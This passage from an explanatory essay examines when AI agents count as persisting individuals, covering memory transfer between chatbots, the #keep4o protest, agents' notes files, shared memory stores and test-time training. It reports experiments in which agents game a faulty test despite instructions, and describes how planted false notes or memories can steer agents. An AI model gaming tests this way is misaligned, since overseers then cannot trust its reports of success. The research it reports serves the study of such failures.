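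### Moving the memory to a rival's model

Users move memories between companies' chatbots mostly by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to give her old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory, with dates and in her own words where possible, including corrections she has made to the assistant's behaviour. She pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as entries. Claude may leave out personal details unrelated to work, and Anthropic warns that the feature is experimental and doesn't always work. To export her memories from Claude, she asks it to write them out verbatim.

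Google introduced a similar tool in March 2026. According to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026), Google says Gemini will understand the same key facts users have shared with other apps. Users can also import their full chat history. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download a ChatGPT or Claude archive and upload it as a zip file of up to five gigabytes. Users can then continue their old chats in Gemini.

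Text stored on one company's system can now affect conversations on another's. The original account also keeps its copy, so the user has created a branch. If stored text were enough to make a lineage one individual, a single AI would now exist partly at OpenAI and partly at Google, running on a different model at each. Few people would accept that. They are more likely to think that Gemini has been given a good briefing about them. This suggests that being the same AI depends on the model as well as the memory.

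### A new model with the same memory

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. They kept their saved memories, but a different model now read them. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, all under one hashtag on the social network X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten codes, and a post could have more than one. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Both figures include the 6.3% of posts that did both.

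Several users had given their chatbot a name. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In Lai's reading, this user saw ChatGPT as only the way to reach Rui, whose existence depended on GPT-4o. Another said that using a new model was like meeting a new person. Others wanted their tool back, and one complained of losing a partner in a creative business.

Lai also tested whether these complaints were more likely to include language about rights or consent when they described a loss of choice. Lai used word lists to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described such a loss. Language about rights or consent appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned any loss of choice and 14.9% of the rest. In the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", the figure was 51.6%. Language about grief and friendship showed no clear increase. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI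 made the change, and that anger is not evidence that anyone thought an individual had ended.

The sample consists of people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, and some accounts posted repeatedly, so it doesn't show how most users felt. The study also didn't record who had memory turned on, so it is not a controlled test of changing the model while keeping the memory. A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers a far larger set of posts from the same movement. Of the roughly 57,400 posts it could classify by theme, about 15% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o and another 9% were about what they found distinctive about it.

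Few of the posts in Lai's sample described taking a companion to another service. Lai attributes this partly to the lack of a way to export it and partly to users seeing the companion as bound to OpenAI's own model. By contrast, some users of Soulmate, a companion app, tried to recreate their companion elsewhere after the app closed, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. Those users thought of the companion as portable, and for them a saved description and some old chats could be enough to recreate it.

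The users who missed GPT-4o may have been missing its character. They called its successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), whose title rejects a change in empathy as the explanation. *This Is So Claude!* argues that users can be attached to a recognisable character even if nobody has settled what continuing thing has that character. The paper also notes that, on Beckmann and Butlin's view, changing the model ends a virtual instance even when the conversation continues in the same window.

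If a per-user lineage requires the same model, it is short-lived, because it ends when the provider replaces the weights. If memory alone is enough, Rui survived the arrival of GPT-5 and could also have moved to Gemini. A middle position requires both the stored memories and a character close enough to the old one. On that view, whether Rui survives depends partly on how closely OpenAI trains the next model to resemble the last.

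## Notes files, project memory and long-running agents

An agent that works on one job for months keeps notes mostly about the job, whereas a per-user lineage depends mostly on facts about the user. The hospital's rota agent, for instance, uses files to keep track of which tests to run, what it fixed yesterday and what it planned to do next. It needs this information no matter who is giving it instructions. Whether its sessions add up to one persisting agent depends on what the files contain and how much the agent uses them.

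### From one session to the next

When a session starts, the scaffold program puts the standing instructions, the notes and the task into the context. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. A single software fix can take dozens of steps. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 41 and 54 steps per task for Claude Code on two sets of coding tasks.

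Each result takes up space in the context. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold has the model summarise the session so far, and the summary replaces the older text. Engineers call this compaction. Gloaguen and colleagues set one agent to compact at 60% of a 256,000-token limit, or about 154,000 tokens. The agent continues from the summary and may compact several more times. Before the session ends, it writes notes on what later sessions will need. The next session starts with a fresh context and loads those notes.

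Compaction loses detail, and the model has to predict which details will matter later. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes complaints from users of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that stay in contact with their users over many sessions. The users report that an agent works well, compacts, and then asks something they answered an hour ago. Menon concludes that the agent before compaction and the agent after it behave as two different entities.

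Compaction doesn't seem to end an agent, since a decent summary carries over the goal, the main decisions and the state of the work, which is enough to link the agent strongly to its earlier self. Compaction also resembles an ordinary restart, because in both cases the model continues from a short text that stands in for a long one. If compaction ended an agent, a restart probably would too, and then no agent could outlast a single context.

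### What the files contain

Many coding agents read AGENTS.md, an open format with the same purpose as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a count of over 60,000 public code repositories with such a file. A typical one lists the commands for running tests, the style rules and the main folders. Developers write many of these files, though most coding agents can also draft one.

A skill file explains how to do one kind of task, such as publishing a new version of the software, and may come with scripts. The agent usually sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full file when a task needs it. A memory tool is a set of commands that let the model create, read and edit notes that outlast the session. Some scaffolds also save notes automatically. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save memories when a session ends and consolidate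 them in background runs between sessions.

Suppose the rota agent finds these notes when it starts work one morning:

```
- Run "make test-fast". The full test suite takes 25 minutes.
- Shift times are stored in UTC.
- Ward 6 shows double bookings in late March. Cause unknown.
- Next: find the cause.
```

By the evening it has changed them to:

```
- Run "make test-fast". The full test suite takes 25 minutes.
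- Shift times are stored in UTC and converted for display.
- Ward 6 double bookings came from the clock change on 29 March.
  Fixed in the display code. The import script has the same fault.
- Locking the bookings table did not help.
- Next: fix the import script. Ask Priya before changing old records.
```

The session may have produced 200,000 tokens of commands, test results and reasoning, and about 70 words of it reach the next one.

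### A project, a role or a persisting agent

The lines about tests and UTC describe a *project*. Any agent, including another company's, or a new human programmer can use them. If three agents load them at the same time, the hospital has three workers on one project, as it would if it hired three contractors.

A file can also define a *role*. Another file in the folder might begin, "You review changes to the rota software. Reject any change that has no test." A different agent can fill this role each day, and two can fill it at once. The role can also be vacant over Christmas without any agent having ended.

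The line that begins "Next" passes an earlier session's unfinished plan to the session that reads it, and the line above records that locking the table failed. A chain of such handovers makes a *persisting agent process*. The line also supplies one of Parfit's connections, between an intention and the later act that carries it out. If two sessions load the line at once, the process forks, and both sessions try to fix the same script.

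Project notes produce a persisting agent process only when they carry work from one conversation to the next, a condition the table of memory designs omitted. If the notes contain only test commands and facts about the code, the six groups in the twelve-conversation example are better described as six projects, each worked on by a series of agents.

### Files that describe the agent itself

Some open-source agents also keep their character in a file, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md. Menon's program, soul.py, describes the agent's personality, values and way of speaking in SOUL.md and keeps a separate log, MEMORY.md, that grows after every exchange. The first version of soul.py placed both files in the context in full. The log eventually becomes too long for the context, so later versions look up the relevant entries.

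The case of Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G. gave Menon the idea of separating MEMORY.md from SOUL.md. Jimmie could form no new memories but still responded to music and could carry out tasks he had learned. An agent that loses MEMORY.md keeps its manner and values. If it loses SOUL.md instead, the memory log may contain enough to reconstruct them. Menon limits the comparison to behaviour, because Jimmie had continuous experience and Menon doesn't claim that agents do.

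SOUL.md is closer to a role than to an individual, because anyone can copy it into ten folders and get ten agents with the same manner and no shared past. MEMORY.md records a particular series of exchanges, so it does more to identify a particular agent. Even together, the two files don't fully determine the agent's character, because a new model that reads them also has the character its own training gave it. The user who missed Rui might not have recognised him if another model had played him from a one-page description.

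Menon calls agents "Lamarckian machines" because a new agent that starts from existing files begins with what the old one learned, much as Lamarck thought offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. "Inherit" fits if the old agent is still running or the new one takes on a different job. But starting a new agent to continue the unfinished work of one that has stopped is no different from restarting the old one.

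### Do instruction files change what agents do?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories. Each agent tried every task with no instruction file, with a file drafted by a coding agent, and with the developers' own file. They also tested the agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no developers' file. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the drafted files lowered it by 2% on the little-known repositories and 0.5% on the popular ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the drafted files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%.

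*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs on three repositories. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without the context file and 56% with it, while OpenAI's Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect about four times in ten. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents had failed at design and careful implementation, not for lack of any fact the file could have given them.

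The files did change how the agents worked. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. One repository in Khatri's study had a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning in context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner, although this result was exploratory and came from five tasks.

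These two studies show that a line in a file can reliably change an agent's behaviour without making the agent more successful. A link between sessions requires only the change in behaviour. The studies don't test whether agents learn, though, because a file written by a person doesn't link one session to the next.

### Do agents learn from their own notes?

To measure learning, researchers have to compare an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting fresh. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this in six fields, from sales forecasting to poker. Each task is a series of problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through them. Their normalised gain is

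g = (r_kept − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_kept is the average score with experience kept, r_fresh is the score when every problem starts fresh, and r_max is the best possible score. For example, an agent using the model Sonnet 4.6 and a notepad forecast furniture sales for twelve successive years. It averaged 0.84 out of 1 with its notes and 0.36 without them, a gain of 75% of the available room.

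Over all six fields the gains were much smaller, and for two of the three models tested both ways, a notepad did worse than keeping the whole history in the context:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

An agent can keep its full history only while it fits in the context window. Claude Code ran each series as one long conversation with compaction and had a gain of 23.9%, so compaction need not hurt performance much. But these series were only 12 to 120 problems long, and an agent that works for months would have to compress far more.

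Jung and colleagues simulated 30 workdays of assistant tasks, with and without the memory built into two agent programs, Claude Code and Hermes. They tested ten models in each program, and memory helped in all twenty comparisons, by 4 to 22 percentage points. Separate memory products sometimes did better than the built-in memory, but not reliably. The study is the clearest evidence that notes help. Its results differ from those for instruction files, probably because a coding agent can find most of what it needs in the code, whereas an assistant has nowhere else to look up what happened last week.

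*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence on the task by comparing sequences designed so that solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks could be reused later with ordinary sequences that had no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly on the reusable sequences. On the ordinary ones, and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit also varied a lot between models and fields.

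Keeping memory from one problem to the next mainly makes research agents faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, and another started fresh on every problem. After a quarter of the time, the persistent copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Sonnet 4.6's persistent copy finished substantially ahead of its fresh one, by 7.6 points.

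In a further test, Qin and colleagues allowed only written "insight cards" to pass between sessions. The cards recorded a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it might fail. Some agents received cards from related problems and others from unrelated ones. For three of the four models tested, relevant cards improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points but slowed the later search. The cards didn't reliably improve the final result for any of these models.

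*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on 120 professional tasks with five levels each. The agents carried memories and skills through the whole series. Claude Code with Opus 5 scored highest, passing 47.7% of the levels. This score reflects both what the model could already do and what it learned during the test, so it doesn't show how much the agent's notes contributed.

### Stale notes and copied errors

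One of the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* has an agent answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns get new formats, so an agent's notes on the old names become wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Agents can also overreact to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. By reacting to each score, it missed the long-run trend it should have been learning.

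The worst case was poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it played each hand with no memory of earlier ones, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent changed style several times during the series, so notes on an earlier style may have hurt its play. The same model with the same kind of notepad had beaten every other system on the sales forecasts.

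A true lesson can still mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong place. Qin and colleagues saw highly specific cards limit Sonnet 4.6 to a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have chosen. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of interference in code repair. Average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when agents looked up lessons only from the same family of tasks instead of from one common memory. In a second experiment, the common memory did slightly worse than never updating the memory. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for a limited context, so even correct and relevant notes may not reach the model.

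Once an error is in a notes file, each session may copy it into the next version. If each session has a one in ten chance of noticing a wrong line, the line will last ten sessions on average, and by then other notes may depend on it. Qin and colleagues recommend recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, so later sessions can check it.

When we count individuals, a mistaken note links two sessions as strongly as a correct one. People also remain themselves while holding false beliefs. The evidence that agents learn unevenly from their notes therefore gives little reason to doubt that they persist, though it does give reason to doubt that persisting agents are always worth having.

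### Two sessions editing the same file

Suppose the hospital starts a second session of the rota agent before the first has finished. Both have loaded the same notes. The first session saves what it learned about the clock change. An hour later, the second overwrites the whole file with its own version, which lacks the new lines.

Later sessions won't see the first session's notes. That session's fix is still in the code, but the explanation is gone, so a later session might undo the fix. If the agents use version control, software that tracks every change to a file, the second session gets a warning and can merge the two versions. The branches then rejoin, as a user's parallel chats do. Whether the hospital has one agent or two at the end of the day could depend on a setting that nobody there has looked at. Stores built for many agents to read and write at once raise this problem on a larger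 scale.

### A copied folder

A contractor copies the whole folder to another hospital and starts an agent there. Both agents have the same notes and the same intention to fix the import script. They are two branches of one group, and their memories give no reason to call either the original.

The first hospital would still say that its agent is the one with access to its live rota. That is a sensible way to decide which agent should do the work and whom to call when something goes wrong, but it identifies the agent by its job. If the hospital deleted its own folder and brought the copy back from the contractor, the copy would have the job, the password and the history up to the day of copying.

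### A person rewriting the notes

If a manager changes the last line of the notes file to "Next: add holiday requests", the agent gets a new task but keeps the rest of its recorded past. An employee doesn't become someone else when her manager gives her new work. At the other extreme, the manager could throw the file away and write a new one from her own knowledge. The notes would then not connect the sessions before the replacement to those after it.

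Without the notes, the code would still link the agent's sessions, because earlier sessions wrote parts of it and later ones would read it. Those links can be strong, since a later session can act on a particular decision that an earlier one made. But the code links each session equally to every human programmer who ever worked on the software. The project would continue, but the agent's plans and its knowledge of what failed would be gone. It would make sense to say that the process had ended, even though causal links between the sessions remained.

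Someone could make a less visible change by adding a false record, such as "Priya agreed that we can delete the old bookings." The next session could not tell this from a note left by an earlier session, because both are text in the same file. Version control can show who changed each line, if somebody checks. Otherwise the agent may carry out an intention that it mistakes for its own but that came from someone with access to the folder.

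### Sub-agents that report back and end

A coding agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Claude Code could have sub-agents search a repository for particular files. The main agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 and the sub-agents on Haiku 4.5. A sub-agent works from a brief, sends back its findings and ends. Its failed attempts don't normally enter the main agent's context.

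The brief links the main agent to the sub-agent, and the report links the sub-agent to everything that comes after. The arrow method therefore puts both agents in one group, even though they run on different weights. One could still count each sub-agent as a short-lived individual. This view fits best when the sub-agent has a substantial job and makes decisions. When it only looks for a file, it is closer to a step in the main agent's work.

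A persisting agent process can include many such short runs, much as a company can finish a long project with temporary staff. If the rota agent ran for forty sessions with five sub-agents in each, it would use at least 240 separate contexts, but the hospital's staff would probably still say they had one agent.

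## Knowledge bases shared by many agents at once

A shared knowledge base is a store that all the agents in a group can read, and many can write to, while they work. The rota agent's notes file, by contrast, normally has one reader at a time. A software company may have dozens of agents working on the same code at once, and what one of them discovers could save the others an hour.

### How a lesson travels in GitHub Copilot

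GitHub, which hosts code for software teams, sells several coding agents under the name Copilot. One reviews changes that people propose, one carries out programming tasks in the cloud, and one works in a developer's command line. Since January 2026, they have been able to share a memory for each repository.

GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that appears in three files. The review agent sees an experienced developer update all three in one change and infers that they must always match. It calls a tool that saves an entry containing the fact, the reason it matters and citations to the three lines of code.

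When another Copilot agent starts a session on that repository, the system adds the most recent entries to the agent's context. Before using an entry, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines. If they still support the fact, it can use the entry and save it again with a new date. If they contradict the fact, the agent should store a corrected version. A newcomer who updates only one of the three files can then get a warning based on the expert's change.

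GitHub has agents check entries when they read them because code differs between branches, and a convention in an abandoned branch may never have reached the main code. A central service that cleaned up the store would have cost more, and agents would still have had to check entries against their own branch.

According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Only sessions run by people with write access can create facts about a repository, and those facts are available only in that repository. A separate set of personal preferences applies across each user's repositories, though the review agent doesn't use them. Since May 2026, the permission prompt has shown whether a new entry will be private or visible to all contributors.

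GitHub tested the memory by giving it to some users and not others. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose less, from 75% to 77%. GitHub calls both differences highly statistically significant but doesn't give the sample sizes. Two months later, it turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

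GitHub also planted false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents consistently caught them. A harder test would use a wrong lesson that cites real, relevant code. Checking citations can't verify a lesson that leaves no trace in the code, such as a client's dislike of weekend releases.

Anthropic offers a more general store for agents that developers build on Claude. *Using agent memory* describes it as a folder of up to 10,000 text documents. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or writable. For example, every agent might read the company's standards but write only to its own user's store. The system keeps earlier versions of each document, so an administrator can see which session introduced an error and undo it. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes the retailer Rakuten reporting 97% fewer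 first-pass errors. This is a customer testimonial with no description of the comparison, so it is much weaker evidence than GitHub's trial.

### When agents read and write at the same time

As with the rota agent's notes, an agent that saves its own copy of a shared entry can silently erase what others have just added. *S-Bus* (2026) reports silent overwriting in all 20 trials with four agents writing to one shared entry. In Anthropic's stores, an application can guard against this by sending a fingerprint of the text it originally read along with its change. The store rejects the change if the stored text no longer matches.

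The fingerprint doesn't help an agent that is already acting on outdated information. In a case from *CoAgent* (2026), agent A repairs faulty settings in a running system while agent B inspects them. After 8.2 seconds, A has fixed three mismatches, but B still has the old value of one setting in its context. Both agents carry out their tasks faithfully, but the system ends up in the wrong state. Giving each agent its own files to write wouldn't have prevented this, because B was relying on an outdated value it had read.

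Conflicting entries also cause trouble, and so can filters meant to block duplicates. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested a commercial memory service, whose maker co-wrote the paper, with pairs of contradictory facts. In all 90 cases where both facts were stored, the service marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But its duplicate filter had rejected 206 of the 400 attempted writes. "The billing service runs in Dublin" and "the billing service runs in Frankfurt" are nearly the same sentence, so the filter can reject a correction as a repeat of the error. The test's repetitive wording probably caused some of the rejections, but the study could not determine how many.

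Duplicates pile up in a shared pool if nothing merges or removes them. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a pool that agents could only add to with one where a model merged and revised the entries. The add-only pool grew to between 462 and 493 entries, and the revised pool to between 1 and 40. Agents using the revised pool scored roughly 1 to 7 points higher out of 100 on all three sets of coding tasks. Agents could retrieve only five entries at a time, so near-copies in the larger pool may have crowded out useful entries.

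Chip designers have precise rules for when one processor's writes become visible to another. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* noted that agent memory had no equivalent rules. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* could cite a first set, with machine-checked proofs. Everyday products may take longer to adopt them.

### How one bad entry spreads

An error in a shared store can mislead every agent that uses it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of six agents ran for six rounds and were given a mixture of true and false information. The researchers then questioned a separate model that could answer only from the team's store. If the store held a false claim that nothing contradicted, the model repeated it 97% to 99% of the time.

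Agents can make a false claim look better supported than it is. When one agent reads the claim, rewords it and saves it again, two agents seem to agree. Li and colleagues tried rules that merged apparent copies and required two independent sources, but these let in a larger share of the false claims (12% to 31%) than of the true ones (5% to 13%).

The best rule accepted a claim only if its source was labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, the model gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer most questions. However, the rule depends on accurate labels. No practical rule consistently rejected falsehoods in every form tested, which included reworded copies labelled authoritative.

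*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error can return to memory indirectly. A faulty rule changes what agents do, and they draw new lessons from the results that contain the same error in different words. Deleting the original entry would leave those lessons in place.

Sharing might also correct errors. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents that had spent 30 hours exploring a virtual island performed worse than newcomers, perhaps because their private notes contained false beliefs. The agents had recorded different false beliefs, so comparing notes could expose some of them. The paper suggests this for future work.

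### How much shared experience helps

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, had ten agents answer 50 questions each while sharing what they learned. The agents' success rate reached 62%, which a single agent needed 500 questions to match. The total experience required was the same, but sharing let the agents collect it in a tenth of the rounds, which is useful to a company that has many agents and limited time.

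Agents can also benefit from the experience of other models. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 34 models access to records of successful runs, mostly by other models. The success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulation rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% when a trained ranking program chose which record to show. On website tasks it rose only from 18% to 20%, a gain of about two tasks out of 88. Models benefited from the records of weaker models as well as stronger ones.

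Other studies disagree about how well memories transfer between models. *MemCollab* (2026) found that a model could benefit less from another model's memories than from memories of its own runs. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026), notes from other models improved two small screen-operating models by 1.9 to 4.8 points, but training their weights on the other models' experience made them worse.

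Hu and colleagues show most clearly when sharing helps. On web tasks, adding other users' experience to a user's own raised the success rate of individual steps by 2.35 to 4.10 points, depending on the model. With one model, sharing raised the rate by 4.10 points when the user's own agent had no experience of the website and by 1.30 when it had about half of the relevant experience, but lowered it slightly when the agent had nearly all of it. The quality of the experience also mattered, since replacing human demonstrations with agents' own recorded attempts lowered the success rate with sharing by 5.9 points.

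Hu and colleagues also tried sharing users' preferences. Agents sometimes applied another person's preference even though the entry was labelled with its source and they had been instructed not to. Sharing procedures is therefore more likely to work well than sharing preferences, and GitHub's separation of the two looks sensible.

### A firm with a manual or a single mind?

In the twelve-conversation example, a store that everyone could read and write gave a count of one individual. For Copilot, the same method could put a large part of GitHub's customers in one group, which is hard to accept because most of their sessions would have nothing in common. An engineer's preferences follow her between repositories and affect what agents do in each. What they do there can lead to a new fact that other engineers' agents read, and those engineers have other repositories, so the links can continue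 from person to person. A chain of strong arrows is not enough to make one individual if each session gets only a sentence or two from the one before. Parfit required many connections at each step for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues take the name of their system from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who used "transactive memory" for the way human groups divide knowledge between members and keep track of where to find it. A group like this can know more than any of its members without being a person. A firm with a good manual is a familiar case, and Copilot's repository memory falls somewhere between that manual and one person's memory:

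| | Firm's manual | Copilot's repository memory | One person's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Staff who look up the page | Later sessions on the repository, while the entry is in use | Potentially anything the person does later |
| Specificity | Usually a rule without the case behind it | A fact, a reason and the relevant lines of code | Often the event itself, including what went wrong |
| Time to take effect | Often weeks | By the next session | Almost at once |

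Copilot is much faster than a manual, and its agents can't forget to read the entries they are given. The service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is faster still, making a new fact searchable a median of 0.83 seconds after saving it. But until an agent in the middle of a task searches again, it may be working from an old version, as agent B was.

Copilot's agents are better described as a group with a shared library than as a single mind. The small amount they share shows this more clearly than the speed at which they share it. Two sessions may each contain 100,000 tokens of reasoning and failed attempts but exchange only 50 words. Neither agent takes on the other's task or intentions, and each treats the other's entry as a report to check against the code.

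A different fleet could be closer to one agent if its members shared their goals, unfinished work and reasons for each decision, and reread the store every few seconds. Any member could then take over from any other in the middle of a job. This would be a persisting agent process with many sessions running at once. The same software could support either kind of fleet, so how close a fleet is to one agent depends on what its members write down and how often they read the store.

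### Similar behaviour without a common memory

Agents that run on the same weights often make the same choices, which can make a fleet look like a single mind even when its members share very little. Bad habits can also spread between agents by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, using six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

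When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A shared store that keeps bad entries visible with a warning label could have the same problem.

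The team record was a small shared memory. In another experiment, Vaid arranged agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent could see only its six neighbours' latest code, and no code was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents influenced one another without a store that all of them could read.

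Some agents behaved alike without any contact because they had the same weights and read the same instructions. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The habit of cheating also carried over only weakly through written notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

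About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The models also differed greatly. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Agents can therefore behave quite differently after reading the same record, and they can also behave alike without sharing one.

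## Test-time training: weights that change within one context

In test-time training, some of the model's weights change as it reads, whereas every memory design described so far keeps them fixed while the model works. If the nurse pastes in forty pages of rota rules, the model answers her question with slightly different weights from the ones it used to read page one. Those weights also differ from the ones it is using to help the student at that moment.

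The main reason researchers want test-time training is to save computation. Ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier text, checks the whole key-value cache for each new token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A set of weights stays the same size however much the model reads.

### One equation

The basic update is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where Wₜ stands for the changeable weights after token t and ℓₜ is the loss (a measure of the model's error) on the current input. It is the same kind of step as in pooled training, with the same gradient ∇ and step size η, but the system takes it while the model reads a single text.

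*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the equation with a model that has no attention and sees only the current token. Given two tokens, the model has to predict a third. As an exercise, it first predicts the second token from the first and updates its weights once to reduce its error. The new weights carry some information about the first token, which the model could not otherwise have used.

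Researchers call weights that change in this way *fast weights* and the rest *slow weights*, a distinction that dates to the 1980s. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as the memory of one sequence of text, and the slow weights as having learned how to write to that memory and use it.

### Storing two facts by hand

The simplest fast-weight memory stores pairs. Each pair has a key k, which works like a question, and a value v, which is the answer. Both are lists of numbers, and multiplying the matrix W by a key should produce the matching value. If the loss is half the squared distance between Wk and v, the equation becomes

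W ← W − s(Wk − v)kᵀ

where s is the step size. Suppose Priya works on Monday morning and Tom on Monday evening. The two shifts have similar keys because both are on Monday:

- Monday morning: k₁ = (1, 0), with the value Priya, v₁ = (1, 0)
- Monday evening: k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with the value Tom, v₂ = (0, 1)

With s = 1 and a matrix of zeros to start, the calculation runs as follows.

```
First pair
  error     W₀k₁ − v₁ = (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0)
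  update    W₁ = [ 1   0 ]
                 [ 0   0 ]
  check     W₁k₁ = (1, 0)         Priya

Second pair
  error     W₁k₂ − v₂ = (0.6, 0) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −1)
  update    W₂ = [ 0.64   −0.48 ]
                 [ 0.60    0.80 ]
  check     W₂k₂ = (0, 1)         Tom
            W₂k₁ = (0.64, 0.60)   part Priya, part Tom
```

The memory now gives the right answer for Monday evening, but its answer for Monday morning mixes the two people because storing the second pair partly overwrote the first. A smaller step overwrites less of the first pair but also stores less of the second. With s = 0.5 for the second pair, Monday morning gives (0.82, 0.30) and Monday evening only (0.30, 0.50).

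If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the first pair would have survived intact. But a two-dimensional memory has room for only two keys at right angles to each other, so a third pair will almost always disturb one of the others. Real models use far more dimensions, and often a small neural network instead of the matrix. They can store much more, but their capacity is still fixed.

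### From separate layers to the whole network

In 2024, Sun and colleagues built test-time training into a layer that can replace attention. As Tandon and colleagues explain, each layer has its own small network, which learns to predict each token's value from its key, using the squared error from the worked example. Titans, a design Google researchers introduced the same year, also learns to link keys with values.

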